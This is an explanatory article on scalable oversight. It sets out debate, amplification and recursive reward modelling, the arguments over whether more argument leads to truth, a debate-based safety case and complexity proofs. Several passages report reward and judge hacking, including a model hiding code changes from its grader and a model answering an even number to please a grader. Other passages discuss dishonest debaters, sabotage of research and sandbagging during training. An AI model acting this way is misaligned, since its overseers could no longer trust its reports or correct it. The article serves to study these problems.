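# Does more argument lead to truth? An assumption in proposals for scalable oversight

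## Scalable oversight and three proposals for it

Scalable oversight is the search for ways for a weaker supervisor to reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. The supervisor may be a person or a smaller AI model that people have reason to trust. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals that much later work builds on: debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. All three use AI systems to help supervise AI systems, and all three need that help to bring the supervisor closer to the truth, not just to a firm opinion.

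### Where the training signal comes from

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quality of an answer affects training only to the extent that the reward reflects it. In the training of MAI-Thinking-1, for example, the model wrote up to 128 answers to one prompt (Microsoft AI, 2026). The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average, then made answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

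A program can score some answers without a judge, by running code against tests or comparing the last line of a calculation with a known result. A holiday recommendation or a research plan has no answer key, so a judge has to score it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers. Their time is expensive, so a second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict their ratings and supplies the rewards in their place. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model is the judge. It often works from a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the judge assesses the criteria one at a time, and the verdicts are then combined into a single number.

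Using AI models to grade other models during training is now ordinary practice. Microsoft AI lists code execution, a prompted AI judge and a trained reward model as its typical sources of reward, and OpenAI publishes instructions for outside developers on using one model to grade another during fine-tuning.

The judge is the weak point, because it can reward a bad answer by mistake. Suppose a traveller asks "Where should I go on holiday?" and a model confidently recommends Bali, overlooking that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. If the traveller has also forgotten the passport, they will give the answer a high score, and training will then favour confident writing over checking such details. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting such errors, or judge hacking when a judge supplies the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*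 (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn reward by mistake.

Giving the judge better instructions does not necessarily stop models from hacking it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small judge model received rubrics written by a much stronger one. Models trained against the small judge still learned to get high rewards by hacking it, as the stronger model's scores revealed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge noticeably changes the trained model, even when the rubric stays the same.

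Companies see the effect in their own systems. Anthropic (2026) found that in some training exercises its model Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of an OpenAI model from late in its training that was asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata beside the request showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

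Anyone who looked closely would catch that last fault, but *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where looking closely is not enough. It ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. In the easiest, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate what to do. Next are tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still are tasks where answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. In the hardest tasks, a person has trouble assessing even an alleged flaw, because the allegation may have flaws of its own. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale". One could wait some years to see how the economy did, but a model would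 learn very slowly from such feedback.

In 2018 this was mostly a worry about the future. By May 2026, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models rivalled the best humans wherever a program can check the answer, while training elsewhere still relied heavily on human labels and model ratings. Specialists can help only so far, since even the best know one narrow area, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* points out. Jan Leike, who led the work on recursive reward modelling, argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress lets models do harder tasks without helping people reliably evaluate harder ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think it natural that developers will use each generation of model to judge the next, in which case a model judge will also usually be weaker than the model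 it judges.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two AI systems debate before a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

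The holiday question is the paper's own example. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would choose it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind.

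The debate follows a single line of argument rather than listing the pros and cons of each destination, and a debater who abandons an answer loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The full tree of points and counterpoints would be far too large for a person to read. Irving and colleagues hope that one path through the tree, chosen by two strong opponents, is good evidence of which answer the full tree supports. They base this hope on a claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and on an analogy with complexity theory.

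The debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts. They learn by self-play, in which one model argues both sides, so the opponents are about equally strong and improve together. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues used self-play on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution when prompted as a solver and attacked it when prompted as a critic. A weaker judge, which stayed fixed during training, then voted eight times on whether the solver had won. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Both roles' rewards were used to update the model.

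Another model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates in a person's place. People still need to give new verdicts from time to time as the debates change. After training, users can skip the debate and read only the opening answer, which should by then stand up to attack. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, cautions in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a single transcript proves little by itself. A win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms, and training over many debates is supposed to ensure this.

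### Amplification

Amplification, which involves no opponent, begins when a person who cannot answer a question directly splits it into subquestions and gives these to copies of the current model. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question, and the model is then trained to produce that answer on its own.

Barnes also applies this procedure to the holiday. The subquestions might be which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost, and whether the passport is ready and the destination requires one. One copy looks up fares, another climates, and another travel restrictions. The person reads the results and decides, perhaps, that an expensive flight to somewhere warm is better than a cheap one to somewhere cold. This decision has to involve values as well as facts, because there is no outside measure of a good answer here. Christiano and colleagues want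 the model to learn the standard from how the person combines the results.

Their training procedure runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person, helped by copies of the model, answers a sample of questions, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model, the "human predictor", learns from these records to imitate the person's part of the work.
3. The human predictor and copies of the main model answer many more questions with no person present.
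4. The main model learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers by supervised learning, that is, by imitating examples.

At first the main model answers at random, so its subanswers are useless and the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone. The model learns to copy those simple answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, the model learns those answers too, and so on. The person and copies of the model together are always a little more capable than a single copy, so the model always has better answers to learn from. If all goes well, the finished model approximates the answers an enormous team of people would have given after dividing up the work, though it may reach them by different steps.

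In amplification, a person helps break the question into subquestions and combine the answers, but never judges a finished answer. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would use the combined answers to define a reward rather than as examples to copy, which would bring the method closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. They see the main difference from debate as the source of the answers to subquestions, which come from independent copies in amplification and from a debater defending a position on the main question in debate.

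### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on the reward model already described. The user gives feedback on outcomes, the reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent (the AI system in training) learns to earn high reward from the model. The user only has to say which results are good, without showing the agent how to do the task. But sometimes the user can't tell which results are good, because the material is too technical, like machine code, or because the effects come too late, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

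Their answer is to train agents in sequence. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on a task they can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps the user give better-informed feedback to train a second agent, A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on. Helpers can provide background information, summarise a large body of material, or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off. Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to assess. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The user would have to read the entire book to score it, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop.

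The same method applies to the holiday if the job grows from naming a destination to planning and booking three weeks abroad for a family. The parents can check one connection, but not every connection, visa rule and cancellation clause in a plan of that size. So they first train an agent on narrow jobs, such as checking whether a transfer leaves enough time or finding out what guests complain about at a hotel. That agent then reports on the complete plans that a second agent draws up. The parents use the reports to decide which plan they prefer, and their preferences train the second agent's reward model.

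A person therefore gives feedback at every level, but leaves a growing share of the evaluation to the helpers. Leike and colleagues regard the method as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of the imitation Christiano and colleagues used.

### What the experiments compare

To test these proposals, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the dominant design, called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise an AI system under some protocol and the experimenter measures whether they perform as well as experts. Many studies simplify this design by replacing the experts with an answer key and, often, the non-experts with a small language model.

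The conditions below follow Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

| Condition | Who argues | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nobody | The question and two possible answers |
| Judge alone, with the text | Nobody | The same, plus the full source text |
| Consultancy | One AI, for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time | A one-sided case, and the chance to ask questions |
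| Open consultancy | One AI, for the answer it chooses | A one-sided case, and the chance to ask questions |
| Debate | Two AIs, for opposite assigned answers | Both cases |
| Open debate | Two AIs; one argues for its own choice, the other against | Both cases |

In the holiday example, the judge alone is like a traveller choosing between two trips from their brochures. Consultancy adds a travel agent who must sell one of the trips, and debate adds a second agent who must sell the other.

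Any condition with an advocate can be run with or without information asymmetry. With it, the debaters or the consultant can read an article that the judge cannot. The judge sees only the passages they quote, which a tool checks against the original. Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information this way because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so experimenters could not easily find debaters who think better than the judge but could easily give them more information. Without information asymmetry, the judge sees everything the debaters see, and any advantage the debaters have comes from skill.

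Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). It models a bad case of present-day training, in which one persuasive system addresses a judge whose feedback doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that this baseline is probably easy to beat, since the consultant is assigned a false answer to argue for half the time. Open consultancy removes that handicap. According to Elasky and colleagues, the closest match to ordinary training with a model judge is a condition in which the judge sees the question and the proposed answer, with no argument for it. Beating assigned consultancy is therefore fairly weak evidence for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues would consider it strong evidence if debate clearly outperformed the judge working alone or even, where there is a hidden text, matched a judge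 who has read it.

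## Where each proposal assumes that more argument leads to truth

Each of the three proposals depends on a claim about a particular kind of argument, not on the broader idea that argument in general leads to truth. A result can therefore refute one proposal's claim without affecting another's.

### Debate: lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues' central claim about debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. If it does, they hope that two trained debaters will reach a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither could win more often by changing strategy alone) where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to this equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without such safeguards.

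The claim compares the work of two debaters. The liar has to build a false case that withstands scrutiny, while the opponent has to find one flaw in it and get the judge to see it. The judge needs to recognise a good refutation, but doesn't need to spot lies unaided. The rules help the refuter because exposing one misleading point is enough to win, even if the liar also made several good ones. Self-play also helps by keeping the debaters evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the opponent couldn't refute.

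In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues make a different comparison. They hypothesize that with optimal debaters, lies are easier to refute than the truth. If a judge readily accepts refutations of lies, and accepts refutations of true statements just as readily, the original hypothesis could still hold, but the judge would learn nothing from a single round of debate. More rounds can help because a refutation of a true statement is itself a lie, so the honest debater can refute it in turn. This works only if the debate lasts long enough for the honest reply and the liar eventually runs out of answers.

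Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) spells out this requirement. Every bad argument must have a flaw that someone can explain to the judge, and so must every bad explanation of a flaw, and so on. Demski also considers a less favorable case, in which every argument, good or bad, has a reply that will convince the judge at first. In Demski's variant of the game, honesty is still an equilibrium in this case, but it may be one of many, and training could find another. After a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Demski conceded that a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if a dishonest debater can keep arguing forever.

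Other work treats the central claim as something to be shown rather than assumed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when debate tracks the truth, and notes that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write that honest strategies need "a fundamental, systematic advantage", which they found in the theoretical models but not reliably in their free-form debates between people. The honest debater has to be able to narrow the dispute to the small part of the argument that contains the flaw, and a dishonest debater can prevent this by repeatedly changing the subject.

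Irving and colleagues also propose a test of whether debate is working. After a fairly small number of statements, further argument should no longer sway the judge. If the last statements still swing the judge from one side to the other, the method has failed. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

The test needs no answer key, so researchers can run it on unresolved questions. But it measures whether a judge's opinion stops changing, and the judge can settle on a false answer. A judge who believed the first speaker and ignored everyone afterwards would pass. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a debate protocol, while passing it is weak evidence in favour.

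### Why a short debate might be enough

Defenders of debate have a good answer to the objection that longer arguments give a liar more room. The debates are supposed to be short. Their claim assumes that both sides play optimally, and a well-played debate should need only a few statements.

For example, a full treatment of the choice between Alaska and Bali would cover Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's low average temperature but pleasant summers, the fact that it is February, and the option of Hawaii, which is warm and in the United States. Each point has replies, which have further replies. The judge sees only four statements, ending with those about the passport and the expedited service.

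Those four can be enough because the debaters chose them after considering the rest of the tree. If Bali had a worse flaw than the passport problem, Alice would have raised it. So when Bob answers the passport objection and Alice resigns, the judge has evidence that the objections she left out are no stronger. This inference depends on how well Alice finds flaws. If she has missed a typhoon warning, the judge will never hear about it, since Bob has no reason to bring it up.

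The judge's opinion partway through a debate is unreliable. The judge favours Bali at first, switches to Alaska after the passport objection, and switches back after Bob's reply, so a debate ends when a debater resigns, not when the judge feels sure. The design allows for some changes of mind and counts them as failure only if they continue to the end. A debate must last long enough to reach a statement that the other side can't answer, but the theory gives no reason to go on after that.

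With perfect play, even the passport would rarely come up. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough. Whenever Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. The later argument matters mainly as a threat, which is why users can eventually read the opening answer alone.

A short debate can also test a long chain of reasoning. One debater states what holds at the halfway point, the other chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat the process on that half. About ten such choices reduce a chain of a thousand steps to a single step. Under idealised conditions, this kind of reduction lets debate solve any problem in the complexity class PSPACE.

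Debate works less well when the case for an answer rests on many weak considerations. If Bali wins because of twenty small advantages, no single exchange will settle the question. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if it is overstated, or that one debater sums up the evidence and the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works when the considerations add up, but they don't know whether it works in general. A debater may also argue that the question has no clear answer, perhaps because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could rebut this by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to weigh.

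A judge who has followed one path does not understand the whole case. Demski is uneasy about this because the judge has to take claims about large computations as true until a debater challenges them. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which described a research programme on debate, Sam Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, a person will have fully understood why it is correct. This is more than Irving and colleagues promise. A debate could bring judges to the right verdict without giving them that understanding.

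### Amplification: asking the right questions

Irving and colleagues write that debate assumes it is harder to lie than to argue against the lie when a person judges. Basic amplification assumes it is harder to lie than to expose the lie by asking questions, when people both ask and judge. This is a stronger assumption because it relies on a person to ask. Alice brings up the passport in the debate, but in amplification the traveller has to think of asking about it. If the traveller forgets, nothing prompts any copy of the model to mention it. Irving and colleagues suggest training the model to ask the questions too, as an adversary of the model that answers them, which would remove this limit and make amplification much more like debate.

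Christiano and colleagues state their key assumption differently, as the claim that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. They stress that the collaboration may be slow and wasteful, because it only has to help "at all". If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model still has something better to learn from. They also note that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, problems that copies of a model wouldn't have.

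That defence works well for inefficiency but less well for error. Amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, so only the person combining the subanswers can judge whether the result is an improvement. The method must therefore also assume that decomposition preserves correctness, meaning that true subanswers add up to a true answer and the occasional false one does not do too much damage.

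Both parts can fail. Even if every subanswer is correct, the conclusion can be wrong because the question was divided badly. For example, someone deciding whether to book a trip to Bali might correctly find that the flights are cheap, the beaches are good and the hotel has rooms, but they still shouldn't book if they don't have a passport. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest human debaters exploit this by dividing the problem in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong conclusion.

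Small errors also compound. Suppose an answer depends on three subanswers, each right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the answer is right about 86% of the time. If each subanswer in turn depends on three others that are each right 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 63%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in experiments on small algorithmic tasks, where accuracy was slightly lower on questions one level deeper because the system first had to answer several easier questions correctly. They note that these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, because a hand-written program split the questions.

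Depth is harder to avoid in amplification than in debate. To find the best of 64 destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs six levels of comparison. In a debate, a debater can answer a proposed destination by naming a better one.

In a comment on Demski's post, Shah distinguishes two assumptions. The strong one is that, for any question, a person can either answer it directly or find subquestions whose answers they can combine into the right answer. The weak one is that some suitable breakdown exists and that a person could check each piece of it, without ever approving a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. Amplification needs the strong assumption, while debate needs only the weak one, provided the debaters are good enough to find the breakdown. Debate therefore relies less on people and more on the AI systems, which is attractive as long as the systems use their skill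 to find good breakdowns rather than invent convincing bad ones.

### Recursive reward modelling: checking is easier than doing

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" may refer to labour, the number of insights needed, or something like difficulty in complexity theory. They support the assumption with the common belief that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. They also compare writing an excellent research paper, which takes brilliance and hard work, with assessing papers, which reviewers do routinely.

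Leike and colleagues admit an exception to this assumption. When the answer is just yes or no, checking it may be as hard as working it out. If an agent says that three weeks abroad will fit the family's budget, the parents can only confirm this by doing the sums. Leike and colleagues say the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

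This remedy brings argument into a proposal that otherwise concerns outcomes, and an explanation that is easy to evaluate may still fool the evaluator. In the blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike calls the advantage of evaluation over generation "a very general principle" and extends it to research on AI alignment. His later talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* considers counterexamples such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code, but still defends the principle for academic research. A commenter on the forum page *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that the principle fails in the case that matters, because training a system to produce research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Another commenter replies that nobody knows how serious this problem is for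 alignment research. The objection seems right about where the danger lies, since a reviewer who can assess an honest colleague's paper may be unable to assess one optimised to pass review.

The recursive part of the method also requires that help at one level not corrupt the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train, or whether the process can dampen them, for example by using several helpers or training agents to look for errors. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, one could show step by step, as in a proof by induction, that the whole series of agents is aligned.

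The helpers also have to cover everything. Suppose the family's helpers check transfer times and hotel complaints, but nobody checks the travel insurance. The planning agent can then raise its score by dropping the insurance to pay for a nicer hotel. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out. This is effectively a small debate.

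### Five meanings of "more argument"

"More argument" can mean at least five things, and an experiment usually varies only one or two of them. The table states each version of the convergence assumption in a form that evidence could count against.

| More of what | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Further replies from both sides make judges more accurate, and their opinions settle before the end | Accuracy stays level or falls as experimenters add rounds, or the last statement still changes many minds |
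| Words | With the number of rounds fixed, longer statements make judges more accurate | Judges do no better with longer statements, or prefer whichever side wrote more |
| Depth of decomposition | Splitting a question further yields at least as many right answers to the original question | Accuracy on the original question falls with depth, even where people approve of each split |
| Skill of the arguers | When both debaters improve equally, judges become more accurate | Accuracy stays level or falls as debaters improve |
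| Private reasoning | A model that thinks longer by itself ends on the right answer more often | Longer thinking turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right |

No proposal depends on the claim that more words lead to truth. Irving and colleagues want short statements, partly so that debaters have too little room to manipulate the judge in a single turn. More rounds matter in debate until one side has nothing left to say. Amplification and recursive reward modelling depend on depth. Private reasoning is a minor topic in the 2018 papers, though Irving and colleagues think it plausible that strong models would learn to test their own arguments internally, and they add that human thought is often not adversarial enough.

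Debate depends most on skill. Training makes debaters better at winning, so if judges become less accurate as debaters improve, more training will make judges less accurate. Someone who claims only that optimal play leads to truth could blame any bad result on imperfect debaters, since no practical system plays optimally, and then nothing would count against the claim. Irving and colleagues don't use this defence. They say that approximately optimal play is what matters in practice, and that their hope of honesty near the optimum is "far from a solid argument". One poor result with weak debaters is therefore little evidence against the central claim. There would be strong evidence against it if accuracy failed to rise over a wide range of skill, with judges who can follow the debates.

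### The assumption as premises of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper.

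Their argument has four main claims. Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game. Near that equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use. So few errors cannot add up to a disaster in this setting.

The second claim contains the convergence assumption. Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess every path. M would cost far too much to run. The assumption then becomes two premises:

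1. Trained debaters give the same answers as a slightly disturbed version of M.
2. For most tasks, all slightly disturbed versions of M's answers are true.

The first premise is that one path can stand for the whole tree. The main threat to it is the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that M would expose but real debaters can't find. The second premise would still be in doubt if every debater were perfect, because M itself could be wrong. Buhl and colleagues divide this premise further.

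Debate leads to truth only if its structure favors true claims over false ones. Some true claims may be hard to argue for step by step, such as a researcher's sense, built up over many projects, of which experiment is worth running. Some false claims may be easy to argue for if a debater uses one word in different senses in different subclaims and the judge sees only the last subclaim. Cross-examination guards against this trick, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol under consideration, does not.

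The simulated judges have to be accurate enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, so the concern is systematic bias. Developers could test for it by comparing the judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, though judges that are accurate there may not be accurate on questions whose answers aren't known.

Finally, M has to be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities it starts from don't change its conclusion. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence for this blank. In prover-estimator debate, a question that fails this condition gets no answer, which is safe but unhelpful if it happens often.

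The first of the four main claims also has a large gap. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out. Training could then appear complete while the model is still far from the honest equilibrium.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after development, whereas established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. This criticism only partly applies to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which includes checks and retraining during use, and the sketch's list of premises is useful either way. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest premises to secure, and call their overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

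## Proofs that the honest side wins under ideal conditions

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Researchers replace the human judge with an algorithm that has limited running time, assume that the debaters play perfectly, and work out which questions the judge will answer correctly. The results are theorems, so any doubt is about how far they apply to people and language models.

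### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps takes exponential time and soon becomes impractical as n grows.

NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs.

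PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computation that uses little memory can still run for a very long time. For example, a 100-digit counter fits on a line or two of paper but needs 10¹⁰⁰ ticks to run through all its values.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Few computer scientists doubt that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the separation of these classes as an open problem, and P versus NP was still open in December 2026. The theorems below hold either way, but if the classes were equal, debate would add much less to what the judge could work out alone.

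### A move for every reply

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have written and outputs yes or no. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If one AI system supplies evidence x for the judge to check, the pair can handle NP. An opponent who may answer with any y adds a further layer:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

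In words, there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge says yes. The holiday question has this form: there is a destination that the traveller prefers to every rival. Longer debates add more layers, so Alice needs a move such that, for every reply, she has another move, and so on.

Goldberg (2022), in the lecture slides *Computational Complexity*, presents this structure as a game. An "exists" player and a "for all" player take turns setting variables to true or false, and the "exists" player wins if a given formula comes out true. Suppose the formula is true exactly when x and y have the same value. If the "exists" player has to set x first, the "for all" player sets y to the opposite value and wins. This is the correct result, because no single x equals every possible y. If the "for all" player sets y first, the "exists" player copies that value and wins, which is also correct,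 because for every y there is an x equal to it.

By a standard result, every problem in PSPACE can be expressed as such a game, with polynomially many moves and a final position that a polynomial-time algorithm can score. Irving and colleagues make that algorithm the judge. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no. Under optimal play, the debater with the right answer therefore always wins, even though the judge scores only one of exponentially many possible lines of play.

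This kind of debate also can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program with enough memory to hold one debate can work through all possible debates in turn, reusing the same memory, and find out who wins.

The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. First, the designer chooses a judging rule to suit the problem, whereas a human judge already has habits of judging. Second, both sides play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that debate reaches a smaller class if play isn't optimal and we count only problems whose answers the judge can verify. The same post puts recursive reward modelling and some forms of amplification in the same class as debate, so the PSPACE result alone is no reason to prefer debate to the other two proposals.

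### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes among numbers of up to n bits. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes is hard because there are 2ⁿ numbers to consider.

Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range. Two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so at least one of her two counts must be false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that count in the same way, and they continue.

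| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have divided the error among the parts differently, but she would then have ended up making a false claim about some other number. If she had told the truth at the start, she could have given the true count for every part, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

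The game took four halvings for 16 numbers and would take 100 for all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The best method for counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 10¹⁵ steps, the square root of 10³⁰, while the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number for primality.

Unlike the judge, Alice has to know the true counts to defend an honest answer, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that the judge's limits need not be what holds the system back.

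### Cross-examination

Halving works on prime counts because each claim is a short, exact number. Other problems have intermediate stages too big to write out in a debate, so the debaters have to summarise them, and a liar can exploit the vagueness of a summary.

This can happen even with primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the first part, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine alone, but Alice has counted 5 twice.

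Cross-examination lets Bob pick out a single step and hold Alice to it. He asks a separate copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, without revealing which part he plans to dispute. If the copy answers yes, the two ranges overlap and the split is invalid. If it answers no, the second count is wrong. If Alice and the copy disagree, Bob shows the judge both answers.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the rule formally. Both debaters and the judge may question independent copies of either debater, the copies cannot communicate with each other, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. Independent copies are easy to arrange with language models, since one can run the same model again without the earlier messages, but they would be much harder to arrange with human debaters.

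In 2020 Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP resembles NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody could read such evidence, and Alice never writes it down, but 100 bits are enough to identify any line in a document of 2¹⁰⁰ lines. Bob names the lines that contradict each other, and fresh copies of Alice report what they contain. Because a copy doesn't know why it is being asked, Alice's only safe policy is to answer from one fixed document. If her answer is false, that document contains an error, and Bob has the computing power to find it.

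### Doubly-efficient debate

Debaters with unlimited computing power are a poor model of AI systems, and assuming them hides the risk that an honest debater might need vastly more computing power than a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the honest debater not have to work much harder than it takes to solve the problem, and that the judge have to do very little. The honest side must still win when the liar has unlimited computing power. Together, these requirements are a mathematical version of the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

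They take drafting a contract as their motivating example. One misplaced comma can cost millions, so a useful training signal depends on every passage being right, but paying lawyers to read the whole document for each training example would be far too expensive. In the simplest protocol:

1. Alice carries out the task by written instructions and records every step, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement.
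2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, or accepts the whole record.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person at most one question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a task takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The proof applies to any task that meets their conditions, which are demanding.

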